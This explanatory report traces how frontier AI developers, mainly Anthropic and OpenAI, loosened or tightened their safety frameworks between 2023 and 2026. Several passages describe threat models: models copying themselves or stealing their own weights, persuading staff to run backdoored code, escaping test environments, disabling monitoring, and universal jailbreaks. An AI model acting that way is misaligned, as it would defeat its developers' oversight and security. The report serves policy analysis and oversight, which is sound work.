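# How frontier AI developers loosened their safety frameworks, 2023 to 2026

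## What are frontier safety frameworks, and what did they first promise?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the first one in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. No law required these documents when they appeared. Each company wrote its own rules, ran its own tests and kept the right to change the text. Several have since changed their frameworks to permit things that earlier versions ruled out. People disagree about why they did so, including whether competition explains it.

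The UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best available. A frontier developer is a company that builds such models.

The frameworks cover a narrow range of harms, and companies handle bias, misinformation and breaches of privacy under other policies. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) focused on disasters on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which a model directly causes and which would not have happened without it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) gave the same figure for economic damage and also included the death or severe harm of "many individuals". Such a disaster could result from someone misusing a model, or from a model acting on its own against its makers' intentions. METR's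 *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a later survey of the frameworks, found that the most common concerns were help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research, which is included because it could speed up the arrival of all the other dangers.

METR, a research non-profit then named ARC Evals, had worked out the basic design and advised Anthropic on its policy. The core of the design is the if-then commitment, which requires stated safeguards to be in place if a model reaches a stated capability. The developer tests the model against a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which stronger protection becomes necessary. It then checks whether it has the required safeguards and decides whether to continue.

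METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) illustrates the logic with a model that could walk a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols. Its developer would need filters, monitoring and trained refusals to stop users from getting that help, and could not deploy the model, even to its own staff, without them. The developer would also need enough security to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, because a thief could remove the refusals. If its security fell short, it would have to protect the weights as well as it could and build no more models with such abilities until its security was good enough.

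METR thought this arrangement could appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry, because development would halt if the dangerous abilities appeared and continue otherwise. The argument holds only if the tests are accurate, as METR noted.

### From a test result to a decision

Anthropic's first policy set out the sequence in the most detail. It sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 was for systems that plainly pose no catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered Claude 2, the company's model at the time, which might offer some information relevant to bioweapons, but too unreliably to be useful in practice. In biology, a model would need ASL-3 safeguards once access to it substantially raised the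 risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with a baseline of search engines and textbooks. The risk a model adds to a baseline is called marginal risk, and the choice of baseline later became contentious.

Anthropic's policy called for tests during training after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that counts better methods as extra computing power. It also called for tests every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. A model could not pass as safe merely by refusing to answer. Anthropic reasoned that someone who stole the model could train the refusals away for less than 1% of the original training cost, so the tests had to measure the model's underlying knowledge.

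To get early warning of dangerous capabilities, Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the level that would trigger a warning and the level it considered dangerous. Tests were to take place at every fourfold increase, so a model that narrowly missed the warning level in one test would reach it by the next, while still short of the dangerous level.

Suppose the half-trained model sets off the biology alarm. If ASL-3 security is ready, Anthropic turns it on and continues training. Otherwise, it pauses training and investigates. If the test was too sensitive, the company writes a better one, amends the policy through its formal process and resumes training. If the model is close to the dangerous capability level, training stays paused until ASL-3 security is in place. If the model has already reached that level, Anthropic locks down the weights immediately, and its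 chief executive and head of information security meet to decide whether the danger justifies deleting them.

The security standard required that criminal and terrorist groups be unlikely to succeed in stealing the model's weights, and that states be unable to steal them without significant expense. Anthropic could train and store the model once it met this standard. It could release the model only if world-class experts also failed to extract help with a catastrophe after spending at least many dozens of hours on each topic, with all the protections switched on. Automated systems would monitor for misuse both inside and outside the company.

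The first step, deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold, was the weakest. Anthropic published a numerical trigger for its test of whether a model could operate and copy itself unaided: passing half of a set of tasks, with one success in ten tries counting as a pass. It had no such number for biology. The company was still working out with outside experts which attacks to worry about, and it acknowledged disagreement over what increase in risk would matter. Deciding whether a model had crossed the biological threshold would therefore depend partly on Anthropic's own judgment.

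### Three sets of promises

The promise to pause drew the most attention. Anthropic wrote that its scheme implied a commitment to stop scaling up its models, or to delay their release, whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to protect them. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, calls this "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. Existing customers would keep the models they already had. Anthropic also had to define ASL-4 before training its first model that needed ASL-3 safeguards, so that the next threshold would be set before any model reached it.

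OpenAI's framework set out four tracked categories, the types of risk for which it would require testing and safeguards: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in each category, once before safeguards and once after. The rating after safeguards determined what OpenAI could do next. The scale for CBRN threats ran as follows:

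| Rating | What the model can do | What OpenAI allowed if the rating still held after safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Give information about as useful as a textbook or search engine | Release and further development |
| Medium | Meaningfully help existing experts to create a known threat | Release and further development |
| High | Enable an expert to develop a novel threat, or help someone with basic training to create a CBRN threat | Further development, but no release |
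| Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, help anyone at all to create a known one, or carry out the whole process without a human | Neither, apart from work that improves safety |

OpenAI would rate a model "high" on persuasion if its output could sway people as effectively as a "country-wide change agent", which OpenAI thought could dramatically affect elections. It would rate a model "critical" on autonomy if, among other things, the model could conduct AI research entirely on its own. OpenAI promised to run its tests as often as needed to catch any real change in ability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled, which was a shorter interval than Anthropic's. It also promised stronger security for any model that rated "high" before safeguards were applied.

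These rules gave OpenAI more discretion than the table suggests. Safeguards counted towards the final score, so OpenAI could release a dangerous model once it judged the protections good enough. It noted that limiting a model to trusted customers might suffice. The chief executive or a delegate made the decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group gave advice but could not block the decision, though the board could reverse it. OpenAI described a pause as a last resort that might still be necessary.

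Google DeepMind (2024) set out seven thresholds, which it called Critical Capability Levels, covering autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. One biosecurity level was the ability to significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. The company was "aiming" to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. If a model set off an early warning, the company would draw up a response plan.

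Critics objected that the document stated aims but made no commitments, and the text largely supports this objection. It described five levels of security and four levels of protection for released models, but left for future work the question of which levels each threshold required. The closest it came to committing to a pause was a sentence saying that if a model triggered a warning before protections were ready, the company "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or else "implement additional protocols" such as more precise tests. A developer could choose the second option and never pause. Still, the sentence set a real, if loose, standard, because both options were meant to keep models from reaching a critical level without appropriate security and to keep those that had reached one from being released without appropriate protections.

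### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, four days after DeepMind published its framework, the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that Google and fifteen other companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. These used firmer language than DeepMind's framework. The other signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI, Mistral of France and Zhipu of China. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would state the thresholds at which severe risks became intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. "In the extreme", the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

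The pledge was voluntary, and each company would set its own thresholds with input from governments and others. The UK Government announced the agreement in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). In it, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but added that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany it.

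Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. By METR's latest count, from December 2025, twelve had published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR had also counted twelve in March 2025, so the list stopped growing soon after the deadline. Six signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu, had published nothing, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had issued a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight.

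### What the frameworks were supposed to achieve

Looking back after two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) described several hopes behind its decision to bind itself in this way. If safeguards were a condition of launching a model, employees who wanted to launch would have to build them, so the policy would act as an "internal forcing function". When it announced the policy, Anthropic (2023) had also hoped for a "race to the top", in which competition would push companies to solve safety problems because doing so would unlock the next model. The company also expected that a model reaching a threshold would provide evidence to show governments and competitors, and that governments might be ready to help by the time the hardest safeguards were required.

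The final hope was that voluntary rules would become law. METR saw the frameworks as practice for regulation, a way to find out which tests work and to train people who could later run government regulation. It also said that voluntary commitments would not be enough. It warned that the tests might not be good enough, and that the policies could increase the risk if cautious developers slowed down and incautious ones did not.

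Some of this happened. In its framework, OpenAI acknowledged other organisations for publishing responsible scaling policies and encouraged the rest of the industry to do the same, though it linked to METR's proposal rather than Anthropic's policy. Governments also adopted the approach. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and Anthropic says the voluntary policies also influenced New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. However, developers still write their own frameworks, so a duty to comply with them is only as demanding as the developers make it.

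The developers presented their frameworks as provisional. Anthropic called its commitments a "current best guess", OpenAI called its framework a "living document", and Google DeepMind expected its own to "evolve substantially". The Seoul signatories reserved the right to change their approaches provided that they explained the changes in public. METR had similarly asked that revisions not be rushed or opaque. At Anthropic, a change needed the board's approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body within the company's governance. Anthropic's own history of the policy lists eight versions up to May 2026. A new version is therefore not in itself a broken promise. But in its first policy, Anthropic expected most updates to be incremental, such as a new safety level or an adjusted test, and could envisage a substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, such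 as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

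## Which changes count as loosening?

Whether Anthropic kept to that expectation depends on what counts as a loosening. A revision loosens a framework if it permits conduct that the earlier text forbade or allowed only on a condition. Conduct here means training, storing and releasing models, as well as testing them less often or publishing less about them. A revision counts whatever its motive, and even if it is wise or harmless, as when a company stops guarding against a danger that turns out to be imaginary. The definition concerns only the text, so a revision still counts if the developer keeps doing what the earlier version required, because the developer is now free to stop.

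Conversely, a change tightens a framework if the new text forbids something the old text allowed, or attaches a condition to it. In a clarification, the developer chooses between readings that the old text already supported. Choosing the lenient reading favors the developer, but doesn't release it from anything it had clearly promised.

Corrections cause more argument. Some rules turn out to be impossible to follow, or to measure the wrong thing, and a developer that replaces such a rule with one that does the same job has corrected its framework. If the new rule leaves the developer freer, the change is also a loosening, though the old rule's faults can be offered in its defence. An if-then commitment is a promise to stop when the developer cannot show that it is safe to go on, so discovering that nobody can yet run the required test should count in favour of stopping.

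Suppose a developer promises to test every three months whether its models can help someone make biological weapons. If a model could help a novice make one, the developer will not release it until outside experts have tried and failed to break its filters, and it will publish the results whatever its competitors do. The developer could weaken this promise in eight ways. It could drop biology from the risks covered, or raise the threshold so that only help to trained scientists counts. It could respond to a crossed threshold with more tests instead of a ban on release. It could weaken the safeguards by having its own staff test the filters instead of outside experts, or make the wording less binding by replacing "will" with "aim to". It could test every six months, publish less, or make the promise depend on what rivals do.

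In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause, which is a loosening on any definition. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, calls that revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy the most significant yet. Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 amendments are harder to classify, but they are a good test of the definition because the company gives its reasons for most of them in the changelog of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

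### Four lapses and a new policy

On 15 October 2024, Anthropic replaced its first policy with version 2.0 and disclosed four instances in which it had not met the full letter of the old one. It had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had changed the tasks in its autonomy test without amending the policy, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment. Some of its tests had left out basic ways of getting the best from a model, such as asking it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer.

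Anthropic judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk. It concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of its compliance. Version 2.0 made the policy more flexible by doubling the testing interval, removing the test specifications and dropping the sixfold buffer. Under this version, three of the four lapses would not have been breaches. The exception was the missing test methods, because Anthropic kept a general duty to find out what a realistic attacker could get from a model. It also began to record the gaps.

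Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the late tests and the missing buffer, which outsiders could hardly have discovered. But when a developer breaks a rule and then removes it, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the rule was bad or merely inconvenient, so the reasons for each change have to be convincing on their own.

### Version 2.0: the tests

The longer testing interval is a loosening. Anthropic still had to run full tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute, but it could now let improvements to a finished model accumulate for six months before testing, instead of three. Anthropic said the shorter interval had led its teams to test often at the expense of testing well. That is plausible, but exceeding the old limit by three days is weak evidence for doubling it.

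In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman, who compares AI companies' safety commitments, thought six months acceptable for the time being but objected to the wording. Anthropic had promised to check "routinely" whether six months had passed, without defining how often. If it checked after five and a half months and again after seven and a half, the full tests could start well after six months. An Anthropic employee replied that the text did commit the company to six months.

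The change to the autonomy threshold went further. The first policy required ASL-3 safeguards once a model passed half of the tasks that tested whether it could copy itself unaided, each of which would take an expert two to eight hours. Version 2.0 turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", at which Anthropic would test the model further and aim to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so. The company said it had originally wanted some threshold while it learned more about the threat, and no longer thought these abilities called for ASL-3.

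Anthropic also added a threshold for AI research. A model would cross it if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company, or if it caused a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024, the computing power used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms were worth a further 2.8-fold, and improvements after training were worth a further threefold. Multiplied together, these give about 35-fold a year. Anthropic set the threshold for acceleration at two years of such progress in one, or 35 × 35, which it rounded to 1,000-fold.

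The new threshold covered a danger that the first policy had mentioned only in its early guesses about ASL-4, but it did not make up for the loss of the old trigger. A model that could replace a junior researcher would almost certainly have passed half of the old tasks long before, so Anthropic's models could now become much more capable before ASL-3 was compulsory. Crossing the new threshold also required only the security half of ASL-3, whereas the old one had required protections against misuse as well. Both the higher threshold and the reduced requirements count as loosening. Anthropic may be right that the old threshold was too low, but it gave no evidence for this in the changelog.

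The sixfold buffer is the provision most likely to have been unworkable. Setting one requires predicting how abilities grow with compute, and Anthropic wrote that the science was not mature enough for that. The buffer was also only ever an aim. Version 2.0 replaced it with informal forecasts of how models would score by the next round of tests. These forecasts do not oblige Anthropic to keep a particular distance from the threshold, so this change is also a loosening, but a slight one.

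Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also dropped the old budget for elicitation, the work of finding out what a model can do at its best. Anthropic (2023) had placed a model in ASL-3 if it could do dangerous things after extra work costing less than 1% of what its training cost, with the best techniques the company knew of. Version 2.0 referred instead to what realistic attackers could achieve using techniques available to a moderately resourced group without confidential information. It also set a minimum of some basic training to make the model follow instructions, use tools and refuse less.

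Anthropic's reason was that specific methods go out of date. A standard based on attackers is arguably more sensible than a fixed percentage, but it leaves out secret techniques that Anthropic itself may have. A model that would have failed the old test could therefore pass the new one. On this point, the amendment both corrects a crude rule and loosens it.

### Was version 2.0 a step backwards?

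These amendments followed from a broader change in how Anthropic decided whether a model had crossed a threshold. Under the first policy, training could continue unless a test produced a warning sign. Under version 2.0, Anthropic had to make the case in a document called a Capability Report that the model was still far enough from each threshold. If it could not do so for a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the case was good enough.

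SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' risk management, thought the policy had got worse. Its critique, quoted in the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, argued that Anthropic had replaced measurable thresholds with descriptions, and specific protections with objectives that the company would later show it had met. Its main example was the autonomy threshold, which had changed from scoring 50% on listed tasks to doing the work of a junior researcher. SaferAI saw this as a request to "trust us". It warned that Anthropic could change the criteria as its models improved, and that competitive pressure would make it more tempting to put scaling before safety. It had expected the policy to become more specific with experience.

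Stein-Perlman agreed with SaferAI that the new AI research threshold was much higher than the old autonomy threshold, that the standard for releasing ASL-3 models was weaker, and that the text was vaguer. He did not think the security standard was weaker, and he saw little change in the biological threshold. He also doubted that the original text had been as precise as SaferAI thought, because Anthropic had described the tasks behind the 50% score as examples and placeholders.

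Readers had a similar argument on LessWrong, in the comments on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. One critic complained that everything now depended on the personal judgment of Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Jared Kaplan, the new Responsible Scaling Officer. Another reader replied that the old policy had not fully specified its tests in advance either, and that the two executives could only accept or reject a case their staff had already made. The critic withdrew both points but still thought the "ifs" in the if-then commitments had become more subjective.

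SaferAI's remaining complaint about lost precision is sound, since "far enough" has no number attached to it. But its critique gave too little weight to the burden of proof Anthropic had taken on, which is a tightening. This made a practical difference in May 2025, when Anthropic activated ASL-3 for its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the biological threshold, though it had not established this.

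Stein-Perlman also applied what he called the "LeCun test", after Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a sceptic about catastrophic risk. A framework passes if it would be strict enough even for a company whose leaders doubted the danger. He thought version 2.0 failed because so much depended on two executives, and he wanted strong outside auditing. An Anthropic employee replied that no organisation could yet carry out such an audit. A METR staff member disagreed, writing that the companies' willingness to share access and information was a bigger constraint than METR's capacity.

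### Why counting changes misleads

Anthropic also rewrote the ASL-3 safeguards. Version 2.0 dropped the minimum hours of expert testing on each topic, and required evidence that attackers were highly unlikely to "consistently" get help with a catastrophe. For internal use and trusted users, access controls and monitoring could replace this testing. Anthropic wanted room to adapt as it learned more about risks and protections.

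Anthropic said it had clarified which attackers its security standard covered, and one commenter agreed that the new list was more specific than the old phrase "non-state attackers". But the first policy had also promised that states could not steal the weights without significant expense, and version 2.0 excluded state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic. To that extent, the change loosened the standard.

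Other changes added duties. Anthropic introduced Safeguards Reports, in which it argues that its protections are adequate, and promised to publish summaries of them and of its Capability Reports. It promised to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it had followed its procedures, and to notify the US government when a model needed more than ASL-2 protection. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns publicly. All these duties remained in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025).

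| Dimension | Looser in version 2.0 | Tighter in version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | – | Adds AI that automates AI research |
| Height of the threshold | Replacing a junior researcher, instead of passing half of a set of tasks | – |
| What crossing it triggers | Old autonomy threshold leads only to more tests and preparation | Anthropic must delete the weights if it cannot secure them, even with stopgaps |
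| Strength of safeguards | No minimum hours of expert testing | – |
| How binding the wording is | No number for a safe distance | Anthropic must show that a model is below the threshold |
| Frequency of testing | Six months instead of three | – |
| Disclosure | – | Summaries of the new reports |
| Dependence on rivals | Anthropic may lower safeguards if a rival crosses a threshold without them | – |

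The entries in this table do not carry equal weight. A tally would make version 2.0 look only slightly looser than version 1.0, but a published summary cannot make up for a threshold that a model reaches much later. Counting entries in the changelog would also mislead, because Anthropic listed eleven changes for version 2.0 but omitted the new provision about rivals, which sits in a footnote. Version 1.0 had expressly ruled out treating other companies' dangerous models as a reason to relax.

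### Version 2.1: the next level's tests

The revision of 31 March 2025 mostly tightened Anthropic's framework. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split the AI research threshold in two. A model that could replace a junior researcher still needed ASL-3 security, but one that dramatically accelerated AI progress needed at least ASL-4 security, which is meant to prevent model theft by attackers with the resources of a state.

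In the same revision, Anthropic withdrew its promise to define ASL-4, including tests that would give early warning, before training a model that needed ASL-3. In the changelog for version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company argued that thresholds did not fall naturally into levels, so requiring evaluations to be defined one level ahead added needless complexity. It said it would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

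This explains why the tests need not come in numbered sets, but not why Anthropic should be free to proceed before writing them. The change is a loosening because Anthropic could now train an ASL-3 model without having settled how to detect the next danger. The effect was smaller than it might have been because Anthropic described the higher thresholds in the same document, although it left the details of the ASL-4 safeguards to a future update.

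The withdrawal attracted attention when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. Anthropic replied that it had defined the higher thresholds and tested the model against them before release. That met part of the original promise, but not the commitment to publish the warning tests in advance. Obsolete later added that Anthropic had discussed the change in a marked-up PDF linked from its page of policy updates. Anthropic's summary on the page itself mentioned the new thresholds and the new promise to review them, but not the promise it had dropped.

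### Version 2.2: who counts as an insider

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic first activated ASL-3. It changed one footnote specifying which of the company's employees the ASL-3 security standard had to stop from stealing model weights. In version 2.0, Anthropic had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but it now excluded all "sophisticated" insiders and promised to guard only against "basic" ones.

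The new definitions count an insider as "sophisticated", regardless of skill, if they have lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore does not cover theft by unskilled insiders who have that access.

Anthropic argued that neither of the dangers behind ASL-3 called for protection against employees capable of stealing a model. It said that amateurs seeking biological weapons were more likely to get help through a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's refusals on all topics, than through a stolen model. It also said that the danger from a model that could replace a junior researcher came mainly from sabotage inside the company rather than theft. Finally, it thought too few employees were capable of theft to affect the risk much.

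Critics found this unconvincing. Someone might steal a model for its commercial value and then lose control of it, which would give amateurs access after all. Criminal groups, which the standard still covered, often break in by taking over an employee's account. ASL-3 also has to be enough until a model reaches the next threshold, and a model that could speed up AI research would be well worth stealing. In its first policy, Anthropic had treated theft as the main reason for securing ASL-3 models.

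The timing led some critics to suspect that Anthropic could not meet its earlier standard and had lowered it to avoid a breach. No public evidence shows whether they were right. The policy allowed stopgap measures that gave the same level of assurance, so the company may have complied throughout. Whatever the motive, the revision is a loosening, and nothing in it tightens the policy in return. Anthropic called the change minor, but whether it is depends on how many employees have the access in question or could ask for it, and the company has not published that number.

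## Which risks, tests and stopping rules did OpenAI drop in 2025?

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, replaced the December 2023 beta. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, moved several other risks to a status with no threshold, and weakened some of its testing promises. It also explained in much more detail how it would decide whether its safeguards were good enough. A new clause lets it adjust those safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones.

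In 2023, OpenAI looked for the smallest set of "tripwires" that would catch any catastrophe it could reasonably imagine. Under version 2, OpenAI instead tracks an ability only if it meets five criteria: there is a plausible route from the ability to harm, tests can measure the ability, the harm would be severe, people could not already cause that harm with the tools of about 2021, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Harm now counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or reaches the old figure for economic damage.

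| Risk | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research category |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tracked |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked, under model autonomy | Tracked, as "AI Self-improvement" |
| AI that survives and copies itself unaided | Tracked, under model autonomy | Research category |
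| Persuasion | Tracked | Outside the framework |

For each research category, OpenAI promises to study how the harm could occur, develop tests, and share summaries of its findings where feasible. These categories have no High or Critical threshold, so a bad result in one does not by itself oblige OpenAI to hold back a model.

OpenAI has a fairly good case for moving nuclear and radiological weapons out of its tracked risk categories. Anyone building a nuclear weapon needs fissile material, specialised equipment and classified knowledge, and OpenAI cannot fully study the problem outside a classified setting. It still builds safeguards against requests for help with nuclear and radiological weapons and tests how well its models refuse such requests.

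OpenAI's decision to move autonomous replication out of its tracked categories is harder to defend. Under the 2023 text, a model rated critical if it could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instruction, or if it could steal its own weights past OpenAI's security. OpenAI could not have developed such a model further unless safeguards lowered the rating. It now considers its understanding of this threat too immature for a tracked category. That is a reason to do more research, but if OpenAI cannot yet measure the threat, it also has less reason to assume that its models don't pose it.

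### What ended with the persuasion category

OpenAI did not keep persuasion even as a research category. In 2023 it had rated models by the grade of human persuasion they could mass-produce. Strong persuasion is rare because it takes effort, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast, and a model could make it almost free. OpenAI defined the four levels as follows:

| Rating | Persuasive effect of the model's content | OpenAI's reason for the level |
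|---|---|---|
| Low | Comparable to "reading a low-quality article" | Such articles are common and have little impact |
| Medium | Comparable to "typical human-written content", such as an op-ed from a reputable news source or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Similar to hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
| High | Comparable, on empirical evidence, to "a country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
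| Critical | "Strong enough to convince almost anyone" to act on a belief that "goes against their natural interest" | A powerful weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

OpenAI also sketched illustrative tests that could place a model on this scale. One compared how much articles by models and by people shifted readers' political beliefs. Another made the same comparison for long conversations with a digital "friend" that was either a model or a real person. Other tests checked whether a model could compromise OpenAI's own security, for example by persuading employees to run code with a hidden backdoor or copy model weights to a new location. All of OpenAI's tests for deception and social engineering belonged to this category.

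Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported for *Fortune* that OpenAI would stop assessing models for persuasion before releasing them. OpenAI also dropped its duty to protect highly persuasive models from theft, for instance by foreign disinformation groups. Version 2 of the framework does mention deception and social engineering in two research categories, as ways for a model to evade safeguards or carry out an attack.

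OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. In Version 2 of the framework, it added that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and cited its work on a standard for tracing where content came from and its support for state laws on the subject. OpenAI also wrote that persuasion did not fit its criteria, but did not say which one it failed.

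An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn thought usage rules were a reasonable way to handle persuasion, because it is hard to test before release and is a vaguer danger than a chemical attack. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called OpenAI's downgrade of persuasion risk a mistake "given the increasing persuasive power" of language models. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutions, objected that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states.

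OpenAI's defence works much better for the lower levels than for the top one. Propaganda about as good as what people write does its damage gradually, and OpenAI can look for campaigns on its own service and ban the accounts behind them. But the old Critical level described a model that could get almost anyone to act against their own interest. Labelling an argument as machine-written would not help someone who could not resist it, and the officials and voters who would have to organise a response would be open to the same persuasion. Usage rules bind only customers, so they would not restrain a thief who had the weights, or a model that manipulated its own developers.

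Persuasion strong enough to reach the Critical threshold may be impossible. OpenAI would have found out by testing models before release, and it could have kept that threshold while dropping the other three.

OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document it wrote to meet Californian and European legal requirements. The framework lists "harmful manipulation", including election interference, as one of four risk categories. It sets capability tiers for the other three but not for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and still prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. Google DeepMind, by contrast, has added manipulation to its own safety framework.

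### From four levels to two

Version 2 also removed the Low and Medium levels, which OpenAI described as not "operationally involved" in its work. On paper, though, Medium had been the highest rating a model could have and still be released. Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing high-risk models with suitable protections, but the old limit had already allowed this if the protections lowered the rating to Medium or below.

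The larger change was in how OpenAI judges those protections. Under the 2023 framework, it would rerun its tests for dangerous abilities with the protections in place. A model trained to refuse would do badly on them, even if a user with a jailbreak could still get the answers. OpenAI now calls this approach flawed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a comparison of the two versions, called it "totally inadequate". Under version 2, safeguards do not change a model's rating, so a model that reaches High stays there, but OpenAI may release it once the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

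This corrects a bad test, but it also removes a fixed limit. In biology, the old rule allowed a protected model to give existing experts meaningful help but no more. The new phrase doesn't specify how much help is allowed. The critic complained that the phrase could serve as the standard for any level of danger, and that OpenAI never said how confident it had to be.

OpenAI tightened some thresholds and loosened others. In cybersecurity, the Critical level used to require a model to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects". It now requires this only for "many hardened real-world critical systems", so a model will reach it sooner. In biology, OpenAI now measures a model's help against the tools of 2021, so it cannot argue that a model adds little because earlier chatbots were already useful. But OpenAI also removed a clause that rated a model Critical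 if it enabled anyone to create a known biological threat. Such a model could now count as High, which allows development to continue.

OpenAI also raised the Critical threshold for AI research. A model used to reach it by doing AI research unaided, such as finding and confirming a way to double computing efficiency. Version 2 requires either a "superhuman" research scientist or a sustained acceleration, in which OpenAI makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Its example is going from the o1 model to o3 in four weeks. The acceleration has to last several months, so OpenAI could learn that it had crossed the threshold well after the fact. At the High level, where a model helps every researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would, version 2 requires stronger security but no safeguards before release.

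The rule for a Critical model became simpler and in one respect stricter. In 2023, OpenAI required both safeguards that lowered the rating and dependable evidence that the model would not begin Critical-level tasks without explicit instructions. Version 2 requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, and it drops the old exception for safety work. OpenAI had not written that standard in April 2025, so it had not established what would allow development to resume.

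### Where version 2 is stronger

The first framework covered measuring danger in far more detail than containing it. Version 2 introduced Safeguards Reports, which OpenAI modelled partly on Anthropic's. In each report, staff list the ways a release could lead to severe harm, match each one to specific protections, give evidence of how well those protections work, and estimate the remaining risk. The internal Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or find the protections inadequate, but the chief executive or a delegate still makes the decision.

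OpenAI also described what a good case would have to show. For every plausible known route open to malicious users, the case must show that they cannot extract the dangerous ability, that monitoring will stop them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Possible evidence includes how much effort expert testers needed to break a model's refusals and how long OpenAI takes to fix a known jailbreak. These are examples rather than requirements, but outsiders can still compare a published safety report with them.

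Another set of safeguards covers misaligned models, which might cause harm without being asked to. OpenAI must have these in place before its staff make large-scale use of any model that rates High in cybersecurity, because such a model might break out of its test environment or disable the monitoring that other protections depend on. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this a clear advance on the 2023 text, which had a single sentence about alignment, but criticizes the fact that only cyber abilities clearly trigger the requirement. It also questions some of the proposed evidence, because a model that caused harm only rarely could behave well throughout testing and still cause harm after release.

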